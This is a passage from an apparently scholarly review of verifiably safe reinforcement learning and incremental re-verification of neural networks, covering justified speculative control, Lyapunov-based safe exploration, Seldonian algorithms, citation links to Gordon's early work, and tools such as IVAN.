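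The engineer first writes a model in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that contain differential equations, and uses a theorem prover to show that the model always satisfies a given property. The model's controller usually leaves some choices open. In the simplest example, a car may either accelerate at a fixed rate A or coast, and the property is that its speed never becomes negative. The proof covers every order in which the car could make these choices but does not identify the best one, which the agent learns by trial and reward.

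A tool called ModelPlex then derives two tests from the model and proves them correct. The controller monitor tests whether an action is among the proved choices. The model monitor tests whether the car's last movement agreed with the equations. Suppose A is 2 metres per second squared and the car, travelling at 10 metres per second, accelerates for one second. According to the model, it should then be travelling at 12 metres per second and have moved 11 metres. If it is travelling at only 11 metres per second, perhaps because the road goes uphill, the model monitor returns "false".

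At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

- If the last movement agreed with the model, the agent must choose an action that the controller monitor accepts.
- If it did not, the agent may choose any action at all.

Removing the restrictions just when something unexpected has happened seems odd, and Simplex does the opposite by handing control to the backup controller. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof assumes the model is correct, so once the model is wrong, the actions on the list may be no safer than the others. On ice, for example, a braking manoeuvre that the proof allows could cause a skid. This is a reason to distrust the list, but it doesn't show that free choice is safe. Fulton and Platzer therefore also tried turning the yes-or-no tests into a measure of how far the system has departed from its model. They reward the agent for reducing that distance, which should lead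 it back to conditions where the proof applies.

Their theorem guarantees the property during learning and for the finished policy, whatever the learning algorithm, as long as the model monitor never returns "false". The reasoning is the same as for Gordon's theorem on deletion and Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov method, but with a continuous check of the environment. This check is needed because an icy road can invalidate the proof, even though a learning step cannot. The monitor detects the ice only after the car has moved, however, so a sudden change could cause an accident before the agent can react.

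The method also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the system, and its basic version assumes that at least one action proved safe is always available. The experimental evidence is modest, and Fulton and Platzer call it preliminary. On a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the restricted agent found safe policies sooner than the same algorithm unrestricted. When the system departed from the model, rewarding the agent for getting closer to the model reduced the number of unsafe states but did not guarantee safety.

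### Several models, camera images and adaptive shields

A single correct model is not enough for a machine that works in varied surroundings, so Fulton and Platzer's sequel, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), considers several possible models of the environment. It introduces "verification-preserving model updates", changes to a model that keep its safety guarantee. These resemble Gordon's safe learning operators but change the description of the environment instead of the agent's plan.

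Both shielding and justified speculative control need somebody to describe the state in symbols. A shield can use the statement "there is a car 20 metres ahead", but a camera supplies only pixels. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls these handcrafted descriptions a major drawback of existing methods, and adds that most of these methods work only in environments that are known in advance and change in discrete steps. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) outlines a research programme on both weaknesses. It proposes safety specifications for vision systems, and software that adjusts the modelling assumptions while the controller is running.

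By 2025 the two lines of research had partly merged. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds directly on justified speculative control but describes the result as a shield. It uses proofs with open parameters so that the shield can adapt, and it derives the controller monitor from the shield's specification by simple text rewriting. The shield still needs a model, a requirement Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledged in 2017, and somebody has to write that model in differential dynamic logic.

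### A stable region that grows with the data

Perkins and Barto's method required the designer to know how the machine would respond to each action. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues let the agent learn this from measurements and re-checked the controller as that knowledge improved.

They define safety through the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller always brings the machine back to its goal. For a pendulum balanced upright, the region contains the small tilts that the motor can correct, and outside it the pendulum may fall. The region depends on the policy, so every learning step can change it, and a bad one can shrink it.

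The method starts with a rough physical model and a policy that is safe in some small region. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives predictions with a measure of their uncertainty, estimates how much the real machine differs from the physical model. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows farther away from them.

To find the region, the algorithm uses a Lyapunov function v. If v falls at every step from all states where v is at most c (except the goal itself), then that set of states belongs to the region of attraction. The algorithm cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid of points and adds a margin for the gaps. The test at a grid point is

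highest plausible value of v after the next step < present value of v − margin.

For example, suppose v is now 1.00, its predicted next value is 0.80, and the margin for the gaps is 0.03. The point passes if the highest plausible next value is below 0.97, the present value minus the margin. If the uncertainty is 0.15, the highest plausible value is 0.95 and the point passes. If the uncertainty is 0.25, the highest plausible value is 1.05 and the point fails, even though v would probably decrease. Like Gordon's fastest checks, the test raises false alarms, but here the agent can remove some of them by taking more measurements nearby to reduce the uncertainty.

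Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Improve the policy according to the current statistical model.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point inside the region passes the test.
3. Identify the states and actions that the agent can try without leaving this region.
4. Try the one with the most uncertain result, using the current policy to get there safely.
5. Add the measurement to the statistical model.

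If a new policy has a smaller region than the old one, the agent can return to the old policy. Checks do not have to run in real time either, because any policy that has passed can keep operating safely in its own region. The agent can therefore wait to re-verify, provided that the machine itself has not changed, whereas an agent under Gordon's scheme might have to do so in the middle of an emergency.

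### From the theorem to the pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the estimated region always lies inside the true region. Under further assumptions, an idealised version of the algorithm also explores as much as is safely possible with the given Lyapunov function.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The physical model gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was safe only for small tilts. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was clearly larger and still inside the true one, and the controller performed much better. The pendulum never fell during learning.

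The experiment did not use the full guarantee. The theory's uncertainty bounds were so cautious that learning would have needed much more data, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set the width of the bounds to two standard deviations. They explain that the test then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once. A region with thousands of grid points could therefore contain some where the test is wrong.

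The grid also limits the method to small machines. With 100 points along each axis, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 points. An arm with three joints has three angles and three speeds, so it needs a trillion. This is the state explosion problem again, caused here by adding joints rather than agents. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary.

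The method combines earlier approaches by re-checking each new policy and restricting exploration to the region that has passed the check. It assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects, that the designer knows a bound on those effects, and that the statistical model's uncertainty estimates are correct. It also assumes that the machine stays the same. The algorithm uses old measurements as evidence about the present, so if the motor wears out, it may continue to treat the old region as safe after the actual safe region has shrunk. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* lists the method among several from control theory with impressive results, but contrasts them with the formal approaches it pursues.

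### Seldonian algorithms: a statistical test before acceptance

All three methods need some model of the environment. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a guarantee that needs only data. They published a later version in *Science* in 2019. They named their algorithms after Hari Seldon, the character in Asimov's novels who uses statistics to predict the future of societies.

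Let D be the data, a(D) the policy or prediction rule that algorithm a produces from them, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when there is too much of it. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, at most one data set in twenty may lead the algorithm to return something unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ, and the algorithm's designer must ensure that the condition holds.

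The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for bad behaviour from the agent's score, but the user then has to choose its size. In an artificial example about job applicants, Thomas and colleagues found that a penalty weight of about 4.9 kept discrimination below the chosen limit on average. Half that weight allowed too much discrimination, and twice that weight made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. Finding the right weight took more data than a real user would have.

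A Seldonian algorithm typically splits its data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to be acceptable, and the other only to test that candidate. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the user keeps the old policy.

Suppose an agent may violate some rule in at most 5 per cent of its tasks. A candidate violates it in 20 of 1,000 held-out tasks, or 2 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the candidate may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck to allow for. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than the observed rate plus

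√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of samples. For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is √(2.996 / 2,000) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 5.9 per cent, and the candidate fails.

| Held-out samples | Points added | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.7% |

The rejection is probably a false alarm. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so the limit it gives for simple counts of violations is looser than necessary. An exact calculation for such counts gives an upper limit of about 2.9 per cent, low enough for the candidate to pass. Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which gives a limit of about 2.7 per cent here but relies on an approximation that can fail when violations are rare. As with Gordon's checks, the designer has to weigh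 false alarms against the strength of the guarantee.

### Grades, insulin and repeated learning

Thomas and colleagues tested one algorithm on the records of 43,303 students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 per cent.

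Another Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new treatment policy was not supposed to cause dangerously low blood sugar more often than the existing one. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this requirement, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. No failures in 200 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

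These guarantees differ in kind from Gordon's because the requirements on grades and insulin concern averages, so a policy can meet them and still go badly wrong for one student or on one day. But Seldonian tests can handle requirements that her methods could not, such as a cap on the probability of an accident for an agent that chooses its actions at random.

This approach also re-checks before accepting a change, but it does not suit an agent that learns repeatedly. Gordon's agent could safely keep trying learning steps until one passed, but a statistical test sometimes accepts a harmful step. If an agent proposes an unsafe change every week and tests each one on fresh data with a 5 per cent chance of error, the probability of accepting at least one can exceed one half after 14 weeks. Testing repeatedly on the same held-out data also weakens the guarantee.

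The designer can divide the permitted 5 per cent error probability among the planned tests. With 100 tests, each may have an error probability of only 0.05 per cent, and Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 samples rises from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Even a candidate with no violations would then fail a test that limits violations to 5 per cent, so each test would need at least 1,521 samples.

The test needs no model of the environment, but it assumes that future tasks resemble the held-out ones. If the agent moves from a factory to an office, its good record in the factory is little evidence that it will behave well in the office. Thomas and colleagues also say that the framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of.

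Researchers still work on the closely related problem of safe policy improvement, where a new policy should perform no worse than the old one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites a paper on this problem, *Deep SPI* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), which uses learned models of the environment. Such models may make better use of limited data, but a guarantee that relies on one also depends on the model's accuracy.

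## What the methods of 2016 to 2019 cited and where they came from

Several of these methods resemble work from around 2000. Fulton and Platzer let an agent learn freely among actions already proved safe, as Perkins and Barto had done. Berkenkamp and colleagues checked each new policy before relying on it, much as Gordon's agents did. Two groups can reach the same idea separately, so reference lists are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, although authors leave out papers they know and sometimes cite papers they have hardly used.

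### Seven reference lists

The table below shows which of seven early works are cited in each of seven later documents. Six of these are the two agendas and four methods of 2016 to 2019, and the other is *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), the standard survey of the field just before them. A blank cell marks an unchecked entry, which counts as neither a citation nor an omission.

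| Document | Gordon (1998 and 2000) | Spears (2006) | Weld and Etzioni (1994) | Sokolsky and Smolka (1994) | Kretchmar (2000) | Perkins and Barto (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Seshia and colleagues, 2017 revision | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| García and Fernández | no | | | | no | no |
| Alshiekh and colleagues (shielding) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
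| Berkenkamp and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Fulton and Platzer (justified speculative control) | | | | | | |
| Thomas and colleagues (Seldonian algorithms) | | | | | | |

The table covers 32 possible citations, counting Gordon's two papers separately, and only two of them exist. Neither of Gordon's papers is in any of the five lists. By contrast, Yampolskiy and Fox, MIRI, and Russell and colleagues all cited her from 2012 to 2015. Still, the seven documents are a small sample, chosen because they are well known or resemble the earlier methods, and other papers of the period may well cite her.

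Searching the reference lists for surnames gives some false matches. Amodei and colleagues cite Geoffrey Gordon, who works on imitation learning, and Seshia and colleagues cite M. J. C. Gordon, who wrote about a theorem prover. Seshia and colleagues also cite Scott Smolka, but for a 2015 report he co-wrote on run-time assurance for adaptive flight control, not for the incremental model checker of 1994.

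### Two passing mentions

Amodei and colleagues mention Weld and Etzioni in one sentence, in a list of earlier calls for work on safety. They accurately describe the 1994 paper as a proposal to formalise Asimov's first law that deals mainly with classical planning, but they don't mention how close it is to one of their own five problems, negative side effects.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't take vases into account. The paper calls for a general way to tell an agent to do its task without needless disruption, and says that there is less prior work on this than on safe exploration. It cites Stuart Armstrong's 2012 writing on low-impact agents as an earlier, informal version of the problem. But Weld and Etzioni had already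 described the same fault in a robot that fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller on the highway, and their planner partly remedied it.

The remedies are similar too. The simplest one that Amodei and colleagues consider is a penalty on

d(sᵢ, s₀),

the distance between the present state sᵢ and the initial state s₀. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint also compares every later state with the initial one, although it forbids certain changes outright instead of adding up a penalty. Amodei and colleagues object that an agent with this penalty would resist all change, including natural changes and the actions of other people. Weld and Etzioni escaped this difficulty only by assuming that nothing except the agent ever changes the world.

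A better baseline might be the state that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive. This is also hard to define, because an agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper could have served as a worked example in this discussion, with an algorithm and a known limitation, but it was cited for raising an alarm rather than for its method.

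The other citation is equally brief. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that Perkins and Barto's agent learns to switch between several safe policies, and object that it is unclear how to find such policies. The objection is fair, and Perkins and Barto had admitted that their method needs a designer who understands the machine. But the sentence omits that Perkins and Barto also used Lyapunov functions, the central tool of both papers. Berkenkamp and colleagues also group the work with methods that keep a system within permitted states, although its main theorem is about reaching a goal.

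None of the lists checked shows a later method built on one of the seven early works.

### What the authors built on

Alshiekh and colleagues credit the idea of a shield to a 2015 paper by Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and two others, which dealt with systems in general, not with learning. Bloem and Könighofer also co-wrote the shielding paper. The underlying technique is reactive synthesis, in which software constructs a program from a specification instead of checking an existing one. Seshia and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner for this technique.

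Synthesis and model checking both belong to formal verification, which explains much of the resemblance to Gordon's work. Alshiekh and colleagues write their requirements in linear temporal logic, turn them into automata, and note that an earlier definition of safe exploration is technically an invariance property. They cite textbooks and handbook chapters for these ideas. Gordon used the same logic and kind of automata, so both could have learned them from the general literature.

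An intermediate step, published by Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu in 2015, is closer still to Gordon's theorem about deletion. Their method synthesises a plan with several permitted actions in each situation, all of which meet the specification, and then uses reinforcement learning to narrow the plan down to the choices that perform best. Learning only removes options, so by Gordon's argument it cannot break the specification. Ehlers and Topcu later co-wrote the shielding paper, which explains that a different approach was needed because the 2015 method does not work with function approximation, the use of neural networks and similar tools to generalise between states.

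Shielding also draws on reinforcement learning, where researchers since the 1990s had studied teachers, often human, who advise or correct a learning agent. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield as a teacher that steps in only when necessary and doesn't have to alter the agent's reward.

For run-time monitoring, Seshia and colleagues cite Sha's Simplex article of 2001, which is as old as much of Gordon's work. In one sentence they also call for verification to be done incrementally as a learner changes, but they cite nothing for it. That sentence is the closest match to Gordon's problem in any of these documents, yet they do not connect it to her or to Sokolsky and Smolka.

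Berkenkamp and colleagues draw on control theory. Their basic stability theorem comes from a textbook on nonlinear systems, and their way of estimating a safe region with a Gaussian process extends a 2016 paper that three of them had written with another colleague. They also found a partial answer to the question of where a Lyapunov function comes from. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate v(x), the total future cost of starting in state x and following the current policy. If r(x) is the cost of the next step and x' the state it leads to, then

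v(x) = r(x) + v(x'), so v(x') = v(x) − r(x).

As long as the cost is positive everywhere except at the goal, v falls at each step, as a Lyapunov function must. The learner therefore also produces a candidate Lyapunov function, which the algorithm still has to test because the agent's estimate of v may be wrong.

García and Fernández describe another tradition, which starts from Markov decision processes. In this model, each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities and earns a reward. An ordinary learner maximises its expected return, the average of its total future reward. In their survey, safe reinforcement learning changes either this objective or how the agent explores.

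They illustrate one alternative objective with an example of Matthias Heger's from 1994. Two policies have these returns, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards:

| | Average return | Worst possible return |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| Second policy | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

An ordinary learner prefers the first policy because its average is one unit higher. A learner that maximises the worst outcome prefers the second, which avoids a possible loss of 266 units. That rule can be too cautious, and in a later test on a simulated cliff the resulting learner was extremely pessimistic.

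In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping some other expected quantity within a limit. A delivery robot, for instance, might have to average no more than one collision per thousand trips. Like the Seldonian limits, this limit applies to an average, so a single collision does not break it. The survey cites sources for such ideas from fields including operations research and finance, going back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 paper on choosing investments, which treats variance as risk.

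Fulton and Platzer's background was in proofs about physical systems. Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance, citing a paper by Platzer and two colleagues among others, but noted that the verification community had not focused much on modern machine learning. Two years later, Fulton and Platzer applied the same kind of proof to a learning agent in their method, justified speculative control.

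Thomas and colleagues took the name "Seldonian algorithms" from Asimov. The titles of the papers by Gordon and by Weld and Etzioni also come from Asimov, but this resemblance does not show that Thomas and colleagues had read them. They chose Hari Seldon because he lives in a fictional universe where the three laws, which make no allowance for probability, have failed to control robots adequately. They imagine that he would have needed probabilistic constraints instead.

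### Repairing a learned policy

Gordon left the repair of rejected plans to future research. Eighteen years later, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) described a way to learn policies as decision trees. Such a policy is a readable series of yes-or-no questions, so it is easier to verify than a neural network. The paper reported checks on a toy version of Pong and on a cart that balances a pole, but still proposed automatic repair of any errors as a next step.

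Other researchers had already started on repair. Amodei and colleagues mention a 2016 paper on "model repair", altering a trained model until it has the required safety properties. Shashank Pathak, Luca Pulina, Armando Tacchella and colleagues combined repair of robots' learned policies with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a bad outcome is instead of only whether it can happen.

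A small invented example shows the principle. Suppose a robot arm reaches past an obstacle by a direct movement 60 per cent of the time and by a detour 40 per cent of the time. The direct movement causes a collision in 5 per cent of cases and the detour in 0.5 per cent. The overall risk is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent.

If the limit is 1 per cent, the policy fails. To repair it, let p be the new probability of the direct movement. Then

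0.05p + 0.005(1 − p) ≤ 0.01,

which gives p ≤ 0.11. The repaired policy may use the direct movement in at most about one case in nine. In a policy with many states, changing one choice also changes how often the robot reaches the others, so the software has to recalculate the risk for the whole policy.

Gordon's theorem on deletion does not cover such limits on probability. If the arm lost the detour, its risk would rise from 3.2 to 5 per cent.

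This research on robots combines learning, model checking and repair, so it is the most plausible place to look for a direct link to Gordon. The table does not include its reference lists, and it remains unclear whether Pathak and his colleagues drew on her papers.

Oleg Sokolsky is a firmer link between the two periods. He wrote the incremental model checker of 1994 with Smolka and a paper with Gordon in 1999. In 2014, Spears recommended his and Insup Lee's work on monitoring to Muehlhauser. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that Sokolsky and Lee wrote with three others, on repairing neural network controllers while preserving safety. Sokolsky's involvement in both doesn't show that the newer repair method uses anything from the older algorithm.

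### Why the links might be missing

The shift from automata to neural networks may well explain why nobody in the sample used Gordon's algorithms. A network has no finite list of states and transitions, so her theorems do not apply to it directly. Amodei and colleagues wrote that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning, and Seshia and colleagues thought that a network would be hard to model even after its training had stopped. The shift does not explain why the shielding paper omits her work, since that paper relies on automata and its method works with any learner because the shield does not depend on the learner's internals.

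A shield also makes re-verification unnecessary, so its designers had little use for a faster way to do it. This explanation seems to fit Alshiekh and colleagues better than Berkenkamp and colleagues, who re-check every new policy.

Venues and vocabulary may also have separated researchers. Alshiekh and colleagues call the views of safety in reinforcement learning and in formal methods "mostly isolated". García and Fernández restricted their survey to the reinforcement learning community and found no established classification even there. The division may have persisted, since Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still describe research on verifying learned policies as "conceptually fragmented". Gordon's titles would have made her work harder to find, because a search for "safe reinforcement learning" would not return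 "Asimovian Adaptive Agents" or a paper about Borgs and Berserkers. She also published under three surnames.

But vocabulary cannot explain why the same survey omits Perkins and Barto. Their title contains the words "safe reinforcement learning", and their article appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which also published the survey. García and Fernández cite another article from the same volume and at least three other works that Barto co-wrote. Gordon's 2000 paper also appeared in a journal they knew, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which published their own article on safe exploration in 2012.

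García and Fernández's survey omits Perkins and Barto, so readers who relied on it would not have come across their work. Amodei and colleagues referred readers to this survey and one other instead of reviewing research on safe exploration at length. The papers on shielding and on stable regions cite the same two surveys, though Berkenkamp and colleagues evidently found Perkins and Barto some other way.

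The age of the early work is a weak explanation. About a quarter of the 138 references listed by Seshia and colleagues, Alshiekh and colleagues, and Berkenkamp and colleagues date from before 2006. Seshia and colleagues cited a 1986 machine learning paper to point out that the idea of a learner explaining its predictions was not new.

It probably mattered more that Gordon had few successors. Researchers often cite their own earlier papers and those of their colleagues, and these lists are no exception:

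- Seshia and colleagues have 74 references, and at least one of the three authors helped write 30 of them.
- Alshiekh and colleagues cite eight works in their review of formal methods, and five of these share an author with the shielding paper.

An idea stays in circulation this way if its originators or their students keep publishing on it. Gordon's 2006 chapter cites nothing later than 2001, and by 2014 she preferred run-time checks. Simplex stayed in circulation longer, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* still cites a paper on an adaptive version of it. Once a method has successors, later authors can start from those. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the shield papers of 2015 and 2018, both papers by Fulton and Platzer, and the survey by García and Fernández.

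The Colorado group does not fit this explanation well. Kretchmar's colleagues extended his method and patented it, yet he is also missing from all five lists. A few successors may not be enough if they work mainly in control engineering.

A missing citation also does not prove that authors were unaware of a work. Seshia and colleagues first wrote their paper in response to a workshop's call for white papers, which are not expected to give a complete history. Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni's paper but not Gordon's 2006 chapter, although they also cite the research priorities of Russell and colleagues, which cites both. They thank Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote those priorities, for helpful discussions. They may have overlooked Gordon's chapter, or seen it and decided that a method for finite plans would be of little use for neural networks.

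## 2020 to 2026: re-checking neural networks and language models after their weights change

A trained neural network is a fixed function. Although it has no list of states to search, a verifier can check whether its output meets a condition for every input in a given range, such as whether a steering command stays within limits for every possible sensor reading. By the late 2010s, several tools could do this for small networks. Further training changes the function, so the earlier result may no longer hold. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for ways to re-check a network without repeating the whole verification.

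Re-checking a neural network after its weights change is harder than Gordon's problem in one respect. Her agents changed one entry in a plan at a time, but training usually changes weights in many layers at once, and a single weight can influence the output for a large share of the inputs.

### Splitting a problem into cases

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the verifier could determine which of these each unit was doing, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula that is easy to check. It usually can't, so it computes cautious bounds on the output instead.

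Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that y is never negative. A crude analyser that tracks only ranges finds that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and 1. It concludes that y lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, so y = 0.
- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so y = −x, which is positive.

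The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every x. In a larger network, the verifier may have to split some cases again on other units. This produces a tree whose end points, or leaves, are the cases the analyser could settle. The method is called branch and bound. With k units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, and Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

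### Reusing the cases after a weight change

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse this tree to verify the updated network. In their worked example, a network with four ReLU units must keep its output at −14 or above. Verifying the original network takes nine calls to the analyser. Four are inconclusive and lead to splits, and the other five settle the leaves. After a small change to the weights, the verifier starts at the five leaves and skips the four calls that would probably be inconclusive again.

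The method is sound because the five cases cover every input regardless of the weights, and the verifier checks each case on the new network instead of relying on old verdicts. If the tiny network above becomes y = 1.1 × ReLU(x) − x, the same two cases prove the property. If it becomes y = 0.9 × ReLU(x) − x, the first case fails, because x = 1 gives −0.1. If the check of a case is inconclusive on the new network, the verifier splits that case further, so the method is also complete.

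If the new network needs the same cases, reusing the tree cuts the number of analyser calls by a little less than half, because a tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes and only the leaves are analysed again. To save more, Ugare and colleagues also remove splits that helped little the first time, and prefer the more useful ones when new splits are necessary. In the worked example, this reduces the five calls to three.

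They built a tool called IVAN and tested it mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, which makes a network smaller and faster. As a stress test, they also changed every weight at random by up to a stated percentage. The numbers show how many times faster IVAN was than verification from scratch:

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
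|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

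For the image networks, the property checked was that no small change to the pixels alters the classification. The geometric mean speedup was 2.4 times for the image networks and 3.8 times for collision avoidance. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, about 43 times faster, after pruning cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28. Easy cases were no faster or slightly slower.

With a random weight change of 10 per cent, reusing the old tree slowed verification for four of the five networks tested, because the useful splits had changed and IVAN wasted time on the old ones. This result matters for learning agents. Rounding disturbs a network much less than the 2 per cent test did, but an agent that learns something substantial may change its weights a good deal. Ugare and colleagues say that fine-tuning also changes a network less than the 2 per cent test did, but their main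 experiments did not include fine-tuning.

One of their theorems comes close to a safe learning operator. It concerns changes to the last layer only. Let m be the margin by which the old proof succeeded, η the largest size of the signal entering the last layer, and ‖C‖ the size of the vector that defines the property. The old tree still gives the same verdict if the total change to the last layer's weights is at most

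m / (‖C‖ × η).

With m = 2, ‖C‖ = 1 and η = 50, the limit is 0.04. Ugare and colleagues use the theorem to explain when reuse works best, but it also means that a verified network needs no new check after a change this small. The limit shrinks with the margin, so the theorem covers only very small changes to a network that barely satisfied its property.

### Checking one layer at a time

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, addressed re-verification for automated driving, where engineers keep improving a network after they have verified it. Some proofs about networks work layer by layer. For each layer, the verifier finds a set that contains every value the layer can produce from the expected inputs, then shows that the last set contains only safe outputs. Cheng and Yan store these sets.

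After fine-tuning, the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps every value in the previous layer's set into its own set. If every layer passes, no expected input can lead to an unsafe output. Each check involves only one layer, and all of them can run at the same time. If a layer fails, the verifier computes a larger set for it and works forward through the later layers until the values fit inside one of the old sets again. In the worst case, the values never fit, and the verifier has to start over.

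The car may also meet inputs outside the range the engineers verified. Cheng and Yan give an example in which two inputs used to lie between −1 and 1 and one unit's old range was 0 to 12. When the inputs may go up to 1.1, the same crude calculation gives 12.4, which is outside the old range. This is an overestimate, because it combines the highest values of two earlier units that can't reach them together. One is highest when the first input is high, and the other when it is low. An exact calculation for just these layers gives a maximum of 6.2. The old range was wide enough to cover the new inputs too, so nothing after this point needs checking.

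Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track by camera. Over four rounds, re-checking after new inputs took between 0.16 and 5.3 per cent of the original time. Re-checking after fine-tuning took 4.2, 4.7, 8.5 and 37.5 per cent. The fine-tuning figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation was larger. The proofs also left out the convolutional layers that process the camera image, because the available tools could not handle them. Cheng and Yan kept those layers' weights fixed during fine-tuning.

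### What the newer methods keep, and whom they cite

Researchers have since improved on IVAN. Elsaleh and colleagues list a 2024 successor by X. Tang and a 2025 method by G. Zhang and others. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), Zhang's method estimates where in the old tree a counterexample is most likely and uses this to decide which nodes it needs to visit.

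Elsaleh and colleagues store combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has proved impossible. When the next question concerns a narrower range of inputs, those combinations are still impossible and the verifier can skip them. This cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds on one task and from 84 to 44 seconds on another. But new weights may make an impossible combination possible, so this method cannot re-verify a network that has learned.

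| Method | What it keeps from the last check | What it must do after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, restarted search for invariance properties | Joint table and marks on states already searched | Search onwards from the changed entry until it meets marked states |
| Cheng and Yan | A range of values for each layer | Check every layer against its old range |
| Ugare and colleagues | The division into cases | Check every remaining case on the new weights |
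| Elsaleh and colleagues | Impossible combinations of unit states | Discard them if the weights have changed |

Gordon's search could reuse most of the old results because she knew which part of the plan had changed. This is probably the main reason her invariance checks were about 350 times faster than checks from scratch, while IVAN is typically two to four times faster. Ugare and colleagues make the same comparison with conventional software, where an edit often affects only a small part of a large program.

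None of the three papers cites Gordon or Sokolsky and Smolka's 1994 incremental model checker. The nearest link is that Ugare and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Lakhnech and others on incremental verification. Sam Owre, who co-wrote that article, had spoken at the 2000 workshop where Gordon presented her framework. The citation concerns ordinary programs and does not show that Gordon's ideas reached the people working on neural networks.

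### Proving a whole region of weights

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) prove in advance that a whole region of weights is acceptable, instead of checking each update. Let θ be the present weights and φ a measure of bad behaviour. They look for a connected region T around θ in which every set of weights keeps the average of φ at or below a limit δ. Finding the largest such region is intractable, so they use simple shapes such as boxes, which give each weight its own range.

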